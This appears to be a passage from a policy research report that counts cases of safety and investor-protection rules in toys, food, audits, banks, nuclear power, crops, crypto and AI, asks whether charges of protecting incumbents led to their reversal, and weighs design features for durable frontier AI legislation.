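The two causes overlap somewhat. Persily thought wider anxieties about AI affected people's views of data centers, and some people in Cygnal's focus groups worried about surveillance. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a "crackdown" could mean almost anything, and safety advocates would be wrong to treat 40 local victories as a mandate for audits and incident reports, since nobody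 voted for those measures.

### Voters, donors and the party in power

None of the American AI or crypto reversals followed a visible public demand to undo the rule. McGuire calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election, but Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of the inauguration. Voters made that possible by changing the government, but they did so for other reasons. The closest case to voters turning against a rule is nuclear power, where Sweden and Belgium abandoned their phase-outs after electricity prices rose.

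That favors a weaker version of the usual explanation based on concentrated industry. To get what they wanted, donors needed to be on good terms with whoever won the 2024 election and to care about the details of policy when most voters didn't, but they did not have to buy the election itself. When the Senate held a roll call vote on state AI laws, other organized groups were also paying attention, and the industry lost.

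The midterms may make lawmakers less afraid of AI money, as Hashim expects, and that would help new safety bills pass. It would do less to protect rules that a president can cancel alone. The public's preference for safety did not prevent the revocation of Biden's order, and it would not prevent another revocation unless many more voters chose candidates partly for their positions on AI rules.

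## How often the charge of protecting incumbents ends in reversal

No dataset shows how often governments undo safety rules that opponents have accused of protecting incumbents. Research on programs, agencies and referendums tracks laws for decades but doesn't record what critics said about them, while research on backlash records the criticism but usually not what happened to the laws. The next best method is to count cases. The nuclear, crop, crypto and AI rules provide 19, but opponents made the charge prominently against only five of them. Adding four American laws, on toys, food, company audits and banks, gives nine cases in which the charge was prominent.

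### Handmade toys and Mattel

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys, many of them contaminated with lead, which can cause permanent brain damage. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which limited lead and certain plastic softeners and required independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under.

A test costs as much for a workshop that sells 50 wooden trains as for a factory that sells 500,000. In MPR News' *Some small toy makers not happy with new toy-safety law* (2008), the founder of the Handmade Toy Alliance said its members supported the standards "100 percent" but that the enforcement made sense only for the large companies that had caused the problem.

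The accusation grew sharper in 2009, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission let Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, do the required tests in seven of its own laboratories. Mattel had recalled more than 2 million toys over lead in 2007. Michael Green, who ran an environmental health group, said the decision gave Mattel a competitive advantage because smaller companies had to pay outside laboratories. Reason's *Plastic Politics* said that Mattel had spent $1 million lobbying for the provision that allowed in-house testing. Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009) supports a weaker claim, that Mattel pushed hard for the provision and spent more than $1 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2008. Other companies could apply for the same treatment, but a firm without its own laboratory gained little from it.

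Congress amended the law in August 2011, by 421 votes to 2 in the House and without a recorded vote in the Senate. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112-28* (2011) covers manufacturers with yearly revenue of $1 million or less, for products of which they made no more than 7,500 units in the previous year. The commission must offer these firms a cheaper way to show that their products are safe, or exempt them from outside testing if no affordable alternative exists. The firms must still obey the lead limits and use outside testing for some of the worst hazards, such as lead paint, unsafe cribs and small parts that a child could choke on.

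The amendment also freed ordinary books from outside testing and most secondhand products from the lead limits. A CPSC commissioner noted in a statement that Congress had refused "numerous calls for halting or gutting" the testing rule. The law counts as weakened on the outcome scale, though only slightly. Mattel kept its right to test its own toys, so a toy maker with $5 million in revenue still faced the disadvantage Green had described.

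### Small farms and the produce industry

The Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more power over farms and food processors. Small farmers objected while it was still a bill. A coalition of sustainable farming groups said the bill would improve "corporate food safety rules" but did not suit small farms that sell to restaurants and local shops. Senator Jon Tester, a Democrat who farms in Montana, complained of consolidation in the food industry and proposed an exemption.

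The final version of the Tester Amendment exempts farms with under $500,000 in yearly sales that sell mostly to local buyers. Beginning Farmers' *Tester Amendment Now a Part of the Food Safety Bill* describes two late changes. Local buyers had to be in the same state or within 275 miles, down from 400, and the FDA gained the power to withdraw the exemption from a farm linked to an illness outbreak.

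Large producers fought the exemption, and thirty meat, pet food and produce groups wrote to the Senate about it (Bottemiller 2010, *Food and Ag Groups Rally Against Tester Amendment*). A vice president of United Fresh, the produce industry's trade group, said it "weakens public health protection" by excusing producers because of their size, location or customers (Food Safety News 2010, *United Fresh*). The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this reaction. But consumer groups, which had no market share to protect, also thought the exemption went too far (Grist 2010). Bacteria can contaminate spinach on a farm of any size, so the producers' argument could be both self-interested and correct.

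The law included the exemption from the start, so Congress had nothing to undo. The FDA has postponed one rule, on tracing food through the supply chain, until July 2028, but the law counts as kept because its main requirements remain in force.

### Audits of small companies

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(b) requires a public company's outside auditor to check management's assessment of the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Like the crypto rules, this requirement protects investors' money rather than health.

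Small companies complained about the cost. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that a company's audit fees typically rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year it became subject to section 404(b). The sample was too small to represent all public companies, but other studies GAO reviewed also found that compliance costs were heavier for small companies relative to their assets. This is a milder complaint than the one against Mattel, since a rule can be hard on small firms without large firms wanting it.

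The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly delayed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Nearly 6,000 companies benefited, but they accounted for only about 6 percent of the value of American shares.

The exemption then grew. SEC staff studied companies just above the limit in 2011 and recommended no new exemptions, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Congress still created one in 2012 for newly listed companies during their first five years, and the SEC added another in 2020 for companies with little revenue.

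In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further. It estimated that its plan would newly exempt 26.7 percent of companies (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objected that lighter treatment would become the default for about 81 percent of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis. The SEC had not adopted the plan by early December.

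Section 404(b) therefore counts as weakened, and investors may have lost some protection. The audit office looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023, and found that 73 percent of the exempt ones reported weak internal controls, compared with 59 percent of the others. Exempt companies are also smaller and younger, which could explain the difference.

### Banks too small to succeed

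The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. They had to hold enough assets they could sell quickly, write plans for closing down safely if they failed, and show that they could survive a severe recession.

Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, led the attack on the Dodd-Frank Act. On its fifth anniversary he told the House that "the big banks are bigger; the small banks are fewer" (Congressional Record's *Fifth Anniversary of Dodd-Frank Act* (2015)). A year later he said it had made businesses "too small to succeed", because small banks could not keep up with the cost and complexity of its rules. According to Kaufman's *Too Small to Succeed?* (2018), the claim that the Act hurt community banks became a "rallying cry" and a justification for repeal.

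The charge of protecting incumbents was a poor argument against Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision, because that supervision applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets and community banks usually have less than $10 billion. In Money and Banking's *Dodd-Frank, the CHOICE Act and Small Banks* (2016), two economists agreed that rules for small banks should be cost-effective but doubted that oversight of the largest institutions explained small banks' troubles. Hensarling's bill to scrap most of that oversight passed the House in 2017 but did not pass the Senate.

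In 2018 Congress instead passed a compromise, by 258 votes to 159 in the House and 67 to 31 in the Senate. It raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets and let the Federal Reserve decide which requirements to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, five American banks with less than $100 billion were exempted altogether, while 13 remained under the full rules because of their size, international business or importance to the global financial system. Other parts of the law helped small banks, but the higher threshold helped banks five to 25 times the size of the biggest community bank. This report counts the supervision as weakened.

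Silicon Valley Bank was one of the five that escaped. It grew quickly, became subject to some of the requirements again, and collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its own response to the 2018 law had "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards", though it also blamed supervisors who had found problems and not made the bank fix them fast enough. The pressure for lighter rules continued after the collapse. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Reserve was planning to raise its size thresholds again.

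### The count

The table defines the charge broadly, marking it "yes" if prominent opponents said that a rule favored large firms or that small firms could not bear its cost. "Change of government" means that a different party or coalition took power between the rule's adoption and its reversal or weakening, or by December 2026 if the rule survived. For state rules, only the state's government counts. EU laws have their own label because no single election can replace the institutions that make them.

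| Rule | Legal form | Charge prominent? | Change of government? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy testing (2008) | Federal statute | Yes | Yes | Weakened |
| Food safety act (2011) | Federal statute | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Audits, section 404(b) (2002) | Federal statute | Yes | Yes | Weakened |
| Stricter bank supervision (2010) | Federal statute | Yes | Yes | Weakened |
| Licenses for all US reactors (1956) | Federal agency rule | Yes | Yes | Kept |
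| New York crypto license (2015) | State agency rule | Yes | No | Strengthened |
| Biden's AI order (2023) | Executive order | Yes | Yes | Reversed |
| Colorado AI law (2024) | State statute | Yes | No | Weakened |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois (2025–26) | State statutes | Yes | No | Kept |
| US reactor aircraft-crash rule | Federal agency rule | No | Yes | Weakened |
| German phase-out (2002) | National statute | No | Yes | Weakened |
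| German phase-out (2011) | National statute | No | Yes | Kept until complete |
| Swedish phase-out (1980) | Decision of parliament, later a statute | No | Yes | Weakened |
| Swedish limit of ten reactors (2011) | National statute | No | Yes | Reversed |
| Belgian phase-out (2003) | National statute | No | Yes | Reversed |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines (1976) | Agency guidelines | No | Yes | Weakened |
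| US field tests of GM crops (1987) | Federal agency rule | No | Yes | Weakened |
| EU GM crop laws (2001–03) | EU directive and regulations | No | EU | Weakened for many edited plants, from 2028 |
| SEC crypto accounting (2022) | Agency guidance | No | Yes | Reversed |
| SEC policy on crypto exchanges | Lawsuits | No | Yes | Weakened |
| EU crypto regulation (2023) | EU regulation | No | EU | Kept |
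| EU high-risk AI duties (2024) | EU regulation | No | EU | Weakened |
| EU general-purpose AI duties (2024) | EU regulation | No | EU | Kept |

The three state AI laws share a row because New York and Illinois took much of their text from California's. The table omits the stablecoin law and the American radiation limits because their outcomes are still undecided. It also omits two crypto reporting rules because their main purpose was to collect taxes.

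| | Rules | Reversed | Weakened | Kept or strengthened | Reversed or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge prominent | 9 | 1 (11%) | 4 | 4 | 5 (56%) |
| Charge absent or minor | 14 | 3 (21%) | 8 | 3 | 11 (79%) |
| All | 23 | 4 (17%) | 12 | 7 | 16 (70%) |

Rules that faced the charge did somewhat better than the others. If the charge were an unusually effective weapon, they should have done worse.

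Proposals that never became rules should be counted separately. The charge of protecting incumbents was prominent against the crypto bill that FTX backed and against California's SB 1047. It played little part in the failure of Canada's AI bill or of three American proposals on securing nuclear material. Opponents of a plan for higher bank capital requirements, which regulators never finalized, argued that it would raise the cost of loans and put American banks at a disadvantage abroad (Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*). This list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because most failed proposals leave little record.

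### How little a small count proves

With only nine cases, the observed reversal rate could be far from the true rate by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Result | Observed rate | Range of true rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, charge prominent (1 of 9) | 11% | 0.3% to 48% |
| Reversed, charge absent or minor (3 of 14) | 21% | 5% to 51% |
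| Reversed or weakened, charge prominent (5 of 9) | 56% | 21% to 86% |
| Reversed or weakened, charge absent or minor (11 of 14) | 79% | 49% to 95% |

A somewhat larger sample would not help much. Four reversals in 15 cases would be consistent with a true reversal rate anywhere from about 8 to 55 percent. To measure a reversal rate near 50 percent to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 100 randomly chosen rules.

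The gap between 56 and 79 percent could easily be due to chance. If someone picked nine of the 23 outcomes at random for the "charge" group, that group would contain five or fewer losses about 24 percent of the time.

These figures also depend on judgment calls. Counting the three state AI laws separately lowers the loss rate among rules that faced the charge from 56 to 45 percent. A stricter definition would require that somebody suggested large firms gain, which arguably excludes the audit, reactor, New York and Colorado rules. Governments reversed or weakened three of the remaining five.

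Whether the charge looks dangerous also depends on one old rule, reactor licensing. Without it, the rules that faced the charge spent a combined total of about 51 years in force or awaiting their start dates, counting each rule until its first loss or December 2026. They had five first losses in that time, or about 10 percent a year, roughly twice the rate at which young federal programs end or change. Including the reactor rule adds 70 years and lowers the rate to 4 percent, which is about normal.

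#### Biases in the cases

The overall loss rate of 70 percent is almost certainly too high for attacked rules in general, because famous fights are overrepresented. When Congress amends a law, it leaves hearings, votes and news reports for researchers to find, whereas a rule that survives minor criticism in the press is soon forgotten.

Recent rules have had little time to be reversed. California's law has been in force for 11 months, and New York's has not yet taken effect. Both faced the charge of protecting incumbents, so including them makes the charge look less harmful than it may turn out to be.

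Opponents also tend to make the charge against rules that are already in trouble. Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's AI law on the day he signed it, before most of the start-ups' campaign against it. In such cases, the rule's existing trouble leads to both the charge and the reversal, so the charge looks more powerful than it is.

The cases are also not independent. The second Trump administration produced four of the 16 losses within about 15 months: Biden's AI order, the two SEC policies and the aircraft-crash rule. The cases counted as "weakened" also differ widely. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its DNA guidelines because experiments had reduced the fears that prompted them, while the SEC gave up its claims against crypto exchanges before any law had replaced them.

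#### A change of government

The outcomes are more closely associated with elections than with the charge of protecting incumbents. All four reversals followed a change of government. Governments reversed or weakened 13 of the 16 rules that were in place during such a change (81 percent), but only three of the other seven (43 percent). This difference is also too small to be conclusive, and it exaggerates the effect of elections, because older rules have had more time both to go through a change of government and to be reversed or weakened for unrelated reasons. The 2011 toy amendment, for example, followed changes of party in the White House and the House, but nearly every member of both parties supported it.

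Differences in exposure to elections do not explain why rules accused of protecting incumbents did better than the others. Among the 16 rules in place when the government changed, four of the six that faced this accusation were weakened or reversed, compared with nine of the other ten.

### Exemption or repeal?

The toy, food and audit laws suggest that complaints about small firms usually end in an exemption and leave the rule standing. Bank supervision fits less well, because the relief went to large regional banks. These laws cannot test an idea that they inspired, so the test has to come from the other five rules that faced the charge:

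- New York kept its crypto license and offered newcomers a cheaper conditional version.
- California, New York and Illinois wrote size limits into their AI laws, which spare small developers the heaviest duties.
- President Trump revoked Biden's AI order completely.
- Colorado exempted small businesses from some duties at the start, but later replaced the law with a milder one for everyone.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still requires a license for every reactor, though it has proposed a simpler process for very small ones.

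That makes two cases of relief for small firms and one repeal, which is barely a pattern. Across all nine rules, there were five exemptions and one repeal. If the two outcomes were equally likely, five or more of the six would be exemptions about 11 percent of the time. The idea that exemption is more likely than repeal is more likely right than wrong, but the evidence for it is thin.

This evidence also mostly concerns bargaining before a rule exists. The food and state AI laws already included their exemptions when they passed, and New York softened its license while it was still a draft. Only the toy and audit exemptions clearly came from a campaign against a law that had already passed.

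The two forms of the charge probably lead to different results. An exemption settles the complaint that a rule burdens small businesses, since even a legislator who believes in the rule can agree that a carpenter should not pay thousands of dollars to test a wooden train. An exemption does not settle the accusation that large firms wrote the rule for themselves. David Sacks called Anthropic's support for laws like California's SB 53 regulatory capture, even though SB 53 already spared small developers.

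An exemption can also lead to a larger retreat from a rule. The audit exemption began with companies below $75 million. If the SEC adopts its plan, the exemption will cover about four in five companies, but not the largest. The toy exemption has stayed close to its original size. Congress tied its revenue limit to inflation, and the limit is now about $1.4 million (CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party*).

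## Which design features helped safety rules survive

Congress wrote the size limit for the toy exemption into the statute, but let the SEC define which companies count as small under the audit rule. Drafters make many choices like this, and some may affect how long a rule lasts, regardless of who attacks it.

### Research on lasting reform

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) argues that reforms last when they break up the network of agencies, legislators and firms that ran the old policy. Airline deregulation did this. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer) notes that the 1978 law contained a sunset clause, which abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board on a set date. After that, airlines that wanted their old protection back had no regulator to ask.

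The Tax Reform Act of 1986 eroded instead. Congress removed many tax breaks and lowered rates, but it kept its old procedures for writing tax bills and did nothing about the lobbying behind the breaks, so each new bill was a chance to restore one. George H. W. Bush, vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate breaks as president. Mehrotra and Bayer conclude that later changes substantially weakened the reform without completely overturning it.

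The airline lesson is hard to apply to safety rules because they usually need a regulator. The nearest equivalent is the 1974 law that took responsibility for reactor safety away from officials who also had to promote reactors.

*Durable by Design?* (Jordan and Moore, 2020) is more relevant because it covers rules that impose costs on industry. Jordan and Moore followed EU climate policy on biofuels, industrial emissions and cars through 15 legal changes up to 2019. They found that all 15 lasted longer than the EU's five-year legislative term, but some of those lifespans were only planned. They expected the 2019 limits on car emissions to run for more than 11 years, but the EU amended them after four to require zero emissions from new cars by 2035. In 2025, it let manufacturers meet that year's target as an average over three years.

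The general direction of EU car policy lasted better than any single rule. In the late 1990s carmakers promised to cut average emissions to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008 or 2009. When the promise failed, the EU passed a binding limit of 130 grams by 2015 and 95 by 2020, and in 2019 it required a further cut of 37.5 percent by 2030. In *Durable climate policies for turbulent times*, Jordan and Moore call this "active durability", meaning that a package of policies can absorb changes to its parts and still reach its goal. They doubt that officials planned this durability by deliberately creating political supporters.

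The record since then is less encouraging. Third Way, an American think tank, says in its memo *A Cautionary Tale* that the EU is looking for ways to delay and loosen its carbon market because costs are rising faster than voters will tolerate.

#### What it takes to pass a law

Legislators don't make more use of features that help laws last because, according to the legal scholar Gabriel Scheffler, the concessions that get a law passed can leave it easier to attack later. He calls these conflicts "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs." His example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which has provided health insurance to more than 40 million Americans.

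President Obama had promised to keep the cost of the Affordable Care Act to around $900 billion over ten years. The official estimate covered only those ten years, so Congress saved money by delaying the main benefits until 2014. For almost four years, most people had little to lose from repeal. Congress also left the states to pay a small share of the cost of insuring more poor people. Scheffler argues that this gave the states grounds to sue, and the Supreme Court then made that part of the law optional.

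No Republican voted for the final Affordable Care Act bill, and Congress has tried to repeal the law more than 70 times. But party hostility doesn't explain all the repealed parts, because many Democrats helped repeal several of them, including taxes on health insurers and medical devices.

Colorado's AI law fits Scheffler's account. The long delay before it took effect gave a reluctant governor time to seek changes and opponents time to get the law replaced.

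### Statutes and executive orders

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, conclude that the form of a policy instrument decides how long its protections last. They mainly studied North Carolina's AI policies but also compared a few federal, European and Canadian cases. In 2024, for example, a White House memo required federal agencies to tell people when AI was involved in decisions about them and to let them opt out. The memo that replaced it in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

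Their other cases fit less well. The requirement that agencies list the AI systems they use also began as an executive order, which Trump signed in December 2020, and it has outlasted two changes of president. Congress put the requirement into a statute two years after the order, which probably helped. Gaikwad and colleagues mention that the EU postponed duties that were in legislation and that Colorado replaced a statute before it applied.

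The 23 rules counted earlier don't support the strong version of the claim either. Governments reversed or weakened ten of the 15 that were statutes or EU laws (67 percent) and six of the eight that rested on agency rules, guidance, orders or lawsuits (75 percent). With so few cases, that gap is too small to be meaningful.

Legal form mattered more for outright repeal. No American statute in the count ended without a replacement, whereas Biden's AI order and the SEC's accounting guidance both did within three years. The only two statutes repealed outright were Swedish and Belgian. They had lasted 13 and 22 years in parliaments where an ordinary majority can repeal a law. Lewis similarly found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. So there is good evidence that a federal statute protects a rule from repeal, but very little that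 it prevents delay, exemptions or a milder replacement.

### Duties that start soon

A rule is easy to postpone before it takes effect, because companies have spent little on compliance and nobody has benefited yet. Social Security, the American public pension, nearly ran into this problem. Workers began paying its tax in 1937, but Congress had scheduled the first regular pensions for 1942. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how the program was losing support to a rival form of aid that paid the elderly poor immediately. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions up to 1940.

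The EU's AI Act is the best example among safety rules, because the EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had not yet taken effect.

Biden's AI order is the best counterexample. Its reporting duty began within about three months, and the order still lasted less than 15.

The evidence for starting early is moderate at best. Legislators tend to allow more time for rules that are hard to carry out, and those rules would run into trouble anyway. The EU's technical standards were late, so an earlier deadline might only have brought the crisis forward. Starting early also works differently for safety rules than for pensions, because companies feel the cost of a new duty at once, while the accidents it prevents go unnoticed.

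A law could begin with cheap duties and add expensive ones later. *Limiting Policy Backlash* similarly recommends making social programs more progressive only after they have become embedded.

### Small-firm exemptions

Exempting a rule's most sympathetic opponents removes their reason to oppose it. The 2011 food safety law is the best example in favor of exemptions, since it exempted small local farms and has kept its main requirements. The best counterexample is the section 404(b) audit rule, whose exemption kept growing.

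The count gave only weak evidence that exemptions prevent repeal, but the lesson about who can change the size limit is clearer. Congress relaxed bank supervision in 2018 largely by raising one threshold, a change that sounds technical and few voters will notice. If the limit adjusts automatically for inflation and only Congress can change it otherwise, raising it further at least requires a vote.

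### Firms with money at stake

Companies that have spent money adapting to a rule may not want it repealed, especially if repeal would help competitors who spent nothing. The EU's carbon market, which makes power plants and factories hold a permit for each ton they emit, is the best example. Jordan and Moore found that electricity companies with low emissions benefited from it and came to defend it. Steel, cement and other energy-intensive industries formed an alliance against it. They first wanted a different policy, then bargained for free permits and delays instead.

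Companies defend the parts of a law that pay them, but spending heavily to comply with a law does not ensure that they will defend the rest of it. The best example is American banks, which spent huge sums complying with the Dodd-Frank Act but, according to Patashnik and Zelizer, seemed to want a diluted law with enough oversight left to give them cover. Health insurers and hospitals preferred keeping the Affordable Care Act to returning to the old system, but the insurers still lobbied successfully against the tax it imposed on them.

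Auditors may not be strong defenders either. Congress exempted nearly 6,000 companies from section 404(b) in 2010, even though those companies would have paid auditors more than $400 million a year in extra fees, assuming only a third of the typical $219,000 increase. Insurers were not important defenders of any safety rule in the count, so the hope that they will protect AI rules rests on theory.

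### Independent regulators with secure funding

An agency that doesn't depend on the president for its leaders or on Congress for its yearly budget should be able to keep enforcing a rule that both dislike. New York's financial regulator, which charges crypto companies for the cost of supervising them, is the best supporting case, but it is weak evidence because no governor has tried to stop it.

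The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows that secure funding does not help an agency much if its own head won't ask for the money. The Dodd-Frank Act created the bureau to protect borrowers and had the Federal Reserve pay for it, so Congress could not underfund it through the annual budget. In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer thought it might build a reputation as a trusted advocate and gain power. In February 2025 its new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress also cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

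Leaving posts empty can also stop a rule from working. The Affordable Care Act set up a board to restrain spending in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. If spending grew too fast, the government had to carry out the board's recommendations unless Congress passed an alternative. Despite this strong protection on paper, the board was so unpopular that nobody ever appointed any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

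Independence has therefore been weak protection against a determined president. It has become weaker since Trump fired a nuclear commissioner in 2025 and the Supreme Court increased his power over independent agencies a year later.

### Similar rules in several places

Repealing a rule saves a company less if another jurisdiction requires the same thing. Seed companies would still have to satisfy importing countries if the United States dropped its rules on GM crops. Similarly, a developer that sells its models in Europe would still have to test the most powerful ones if California repealed SB 53.

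Spreading rules across jurisdictions also gives more officials a reason to defend them. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. In 2025, state officials from both parties helped defeat the proposed freeze on such laws in the Senate.

However, the large number of state laws is also the main argument for a single federal one. The FRONTIER Act would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are so similar that one clause would be enough. European experience isn't reassuring either, since Sweden and Belgium abandoned their nuclear phase-outs while Germany completed its own. The idea is sensible, but the Senate vote is the only good evidence for it so far.

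### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to evaluate a law by a certain date and propose changes if needed, while the law stays in force. The EU's 2003 carbon market law required an evaluation by June 2006, which let the European Commission document the law's failings and start work on a stricter version without first getting governments to agree. Jordan and Moore found the same pattern in the rules for cars.

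Biofuels were the exception. The EU passed four laws on them between 2003 and 2018 as evidence grew that some fuel crops harmed the environment. Each revision reopened the fight, the original coalition split, and investors could not tell which fuels the EU would support next. The revisions may well have been right, but they did not make the policy stable.

Who carries out the review also matters. The European Commission wanted stronger climate rules and alone could propose them. In the United States, an agency under the president would usually carry out the review, and a hostile president could use it to loosen the rule. Evidence for review clauses is fairly good in the EU and weak in the United States.

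A sunset clause on the rule itself is far riskier, because the rule ends unless supporters win another vote, which opponents can block. From 2007, a program that Congress renewed for limited periods required American plants with dangerous chemicals to protect them from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the program expired. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, also expired after ten years. Scheffler gives an example from social policy, an expanded child tax credit that Congress passed in March 2021 and let expire that December.

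Some laws do get renewed, such as the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability. It dates from 1957, and Congress most recently extended it in 2024. But the nuclear industry wants this law, so it is a poor model for a rule that companies oppose.

### Votes from both parties

A party that helped pass a law has less reason to campaign against it. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that the more legislators voted against a law, the more likely a later Congress was to amend it. Some of those amendments were friendly to the law, so the finding is more about whether laws change than whether they weaken. Maltzman and Shipan also found that laws passed when one party controlled the government kept their original form better than laws passed under divided control, which is evidence against the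 idea that compromise makes laws last.

The four federal safety and investor-protection laws in the earlier count do not fit the theory well.

| Law | Final House vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of internal controls (2002) | 423–3 | Weakened |
| Toy testing (2008) | 424–1 | Weakened |
| Stricter bank supervision (2010) | 237–192 | Weakened |
| Food safety (2011) | 215–144 | Kept |

Both laws that Congress passed almost unanimously were later weakened. Congress had passed them quickly after scandals, and once the anger faded, neither party had a special reason to defend every detail.

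Votes from both parties are useful mainly because a US statute usually needs 60 senators to pass. The evidence that they protect it afterward is mixed. The strongest counterexample is a 1988 expansion of Medicare, which passed with large majorities and President Reagan's agreement. The richest beneficiaries would have paid up to $800 a year extra, and opponents falsely claimed that everyone would. Congress repealed most of the expansion 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. The Affordable Care Act had no Republican support and is still in force.

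### Objections to making rules last

Making a rule durable can also preserve its mistakes. *Designing Climate Policy in the European Union* points out that EU laws are hard to undo because many governments and institutions must agree on them, but that this also makes them hard to update. A policy whose text stays the same while the world changes becomes less effective, which political scientists call policy drift. For this reason, Jordan and Moore think it would be wrong to lock in climate policies completely. The objection is stronger for AI rules because AI changes faster than cars do. Within a few years, a threshold based on training computation could miss a dangerous model or cover hundreds of harmless ones.

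Weak rules are often the easiest to keep. The EU's voluntary agreement with carmakers lasted almost ten years, but Jordan and Moore think that emissions would probably have been much the same without it. SB 53 has lasted so far partly because it requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Advocates who judge a law only by whether it lasts will tend to favor laws too weak for opponents to bother attacking. They should consider both how much risk a rule prevents each year and how many years it is likely to last.

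Finally, a durable power passes to every later government, including ones that may abuse it. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this problem mathematically for governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. In the model, one government sets up safeguards and standard checks, and a successor with a known chance of being authoritarian inherits them. Some actions are clearly legal or clearly illegal, but many are disputed, and the checks must mark each one "pass" or "flag".

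Consistent checks make open violations easier to catch, but they also let a dishonest insider try variations to learn what will pass. Peterson shows that once the checks deter blatant violations, standardizing the checks further can increase the danger. A later democratic government may also find the system hard to dismantle.

Peterson's model applies to laws on frontier AI only by analogy, since it contains no data and isn't about those laws, but the analogy is worrying. If a statute allowed emergency orders against unsafe AI models, officials who wanted to punish a company could learn which claims of imminent risk the courts accept. In June 2026, the government restricted models from two companies while it was in a legal dispute with one of them. The features that protect a safety power from repeal would also protect it if officials abused it.

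### A hypothetical frontier AI statute

Suppose Congress passes a frontier AI law in July 2027 with these clauses.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, adjusted for inflation, must also publish safety plans and undergo audits. |
| Start | Reports and safety plans begin after 90 days, audits after 12 months. |
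| Default standard | If the regulator has not written audit standards in time, a basic standard in the statute applies. |
| Auditors | Licensed firms, paid by the developers, publish their main findings. |
| Regulator | A commission with members from both parties, paid for by fixed fees on large developers. |
| States | State attorneys general may enforce the federal duties. Federal law overrides similar state duties only while the federal ones are in force. |
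| Review | Outside experts report every three years. The regulator may lower the computing threshold, but only Congress may raise it. |
| Emergency orders | The regulator may block a dangerous model for 45 days, with written reasons and quick court review. This power expires after five years unless Congress renews it. |

Suppose a president who opposes the law takes office in January 2029. An executive order cannot repeal it, and a repeal bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, so the president's allies look for less visible methods.

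Opponents might try delay first. Developers have been filing incident reports since October 2027, and the first audits began in July 2028. If the sponsors had allowed 18 months for the audits instead of 12, the first would have been due in the new president's first month, when postponing them would have been easiest. The default standard lets audits proceed even if a slow or unwilling regulator writes no standard of its own. Congress did something similar in 1984, when it passed a ban on burying certain hazardous wastes that would take effect automatically if the EPA missed its deadlines.

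The coverage clause gives opponents less to exploit than the bank or audit rules did. Start-ups already escape the expensive duties, and officials cannot exempt more companies by redefining "large" or use the review clause to raise the computing threshold. This also means that if ordinary models pass 10²⁶ operations within a few years, their developers will have to report incidents for no good reason until Congress acts.

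The commission is the weakest part because the president could fire its members and appoint others who don't enforce the law. Fixed fees would still fund the commission, but the new members could leave the money unspent. The main safeguard against this is state attorneys general, who were given a similar role by Congress in the 2008 toy law. They could sue a developer that stopped publishing safety plans, as long as at least one attorney general with enough lawyers was willing.

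The clause on state law also makes repeal less attractive to the industry. If Congress repealed the federal duties, the state duties in California, New York and Illinois would apply again. A large developer that disliked the federal audits might still prefer them to three sets of state rules. The auditors would lobby to keep their contracts, though perhaps not to keep the audits strict. Publishing the auditors' findings would at least let outsiders notice if every developer passed every year.

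The president might prefer to use the emergency power rather than remove it. Even an order that a court later overturned could delay a company's release of a model for several weeks, which might cost it a great deal. An expiry date would be a mistake for the reporting duties, but it makes sense for the emergency power because Congress would have to review how officials had used that power before extending it. But a blocked vote, like the one on chemical plants, could let the power lapse just when the government needed it.

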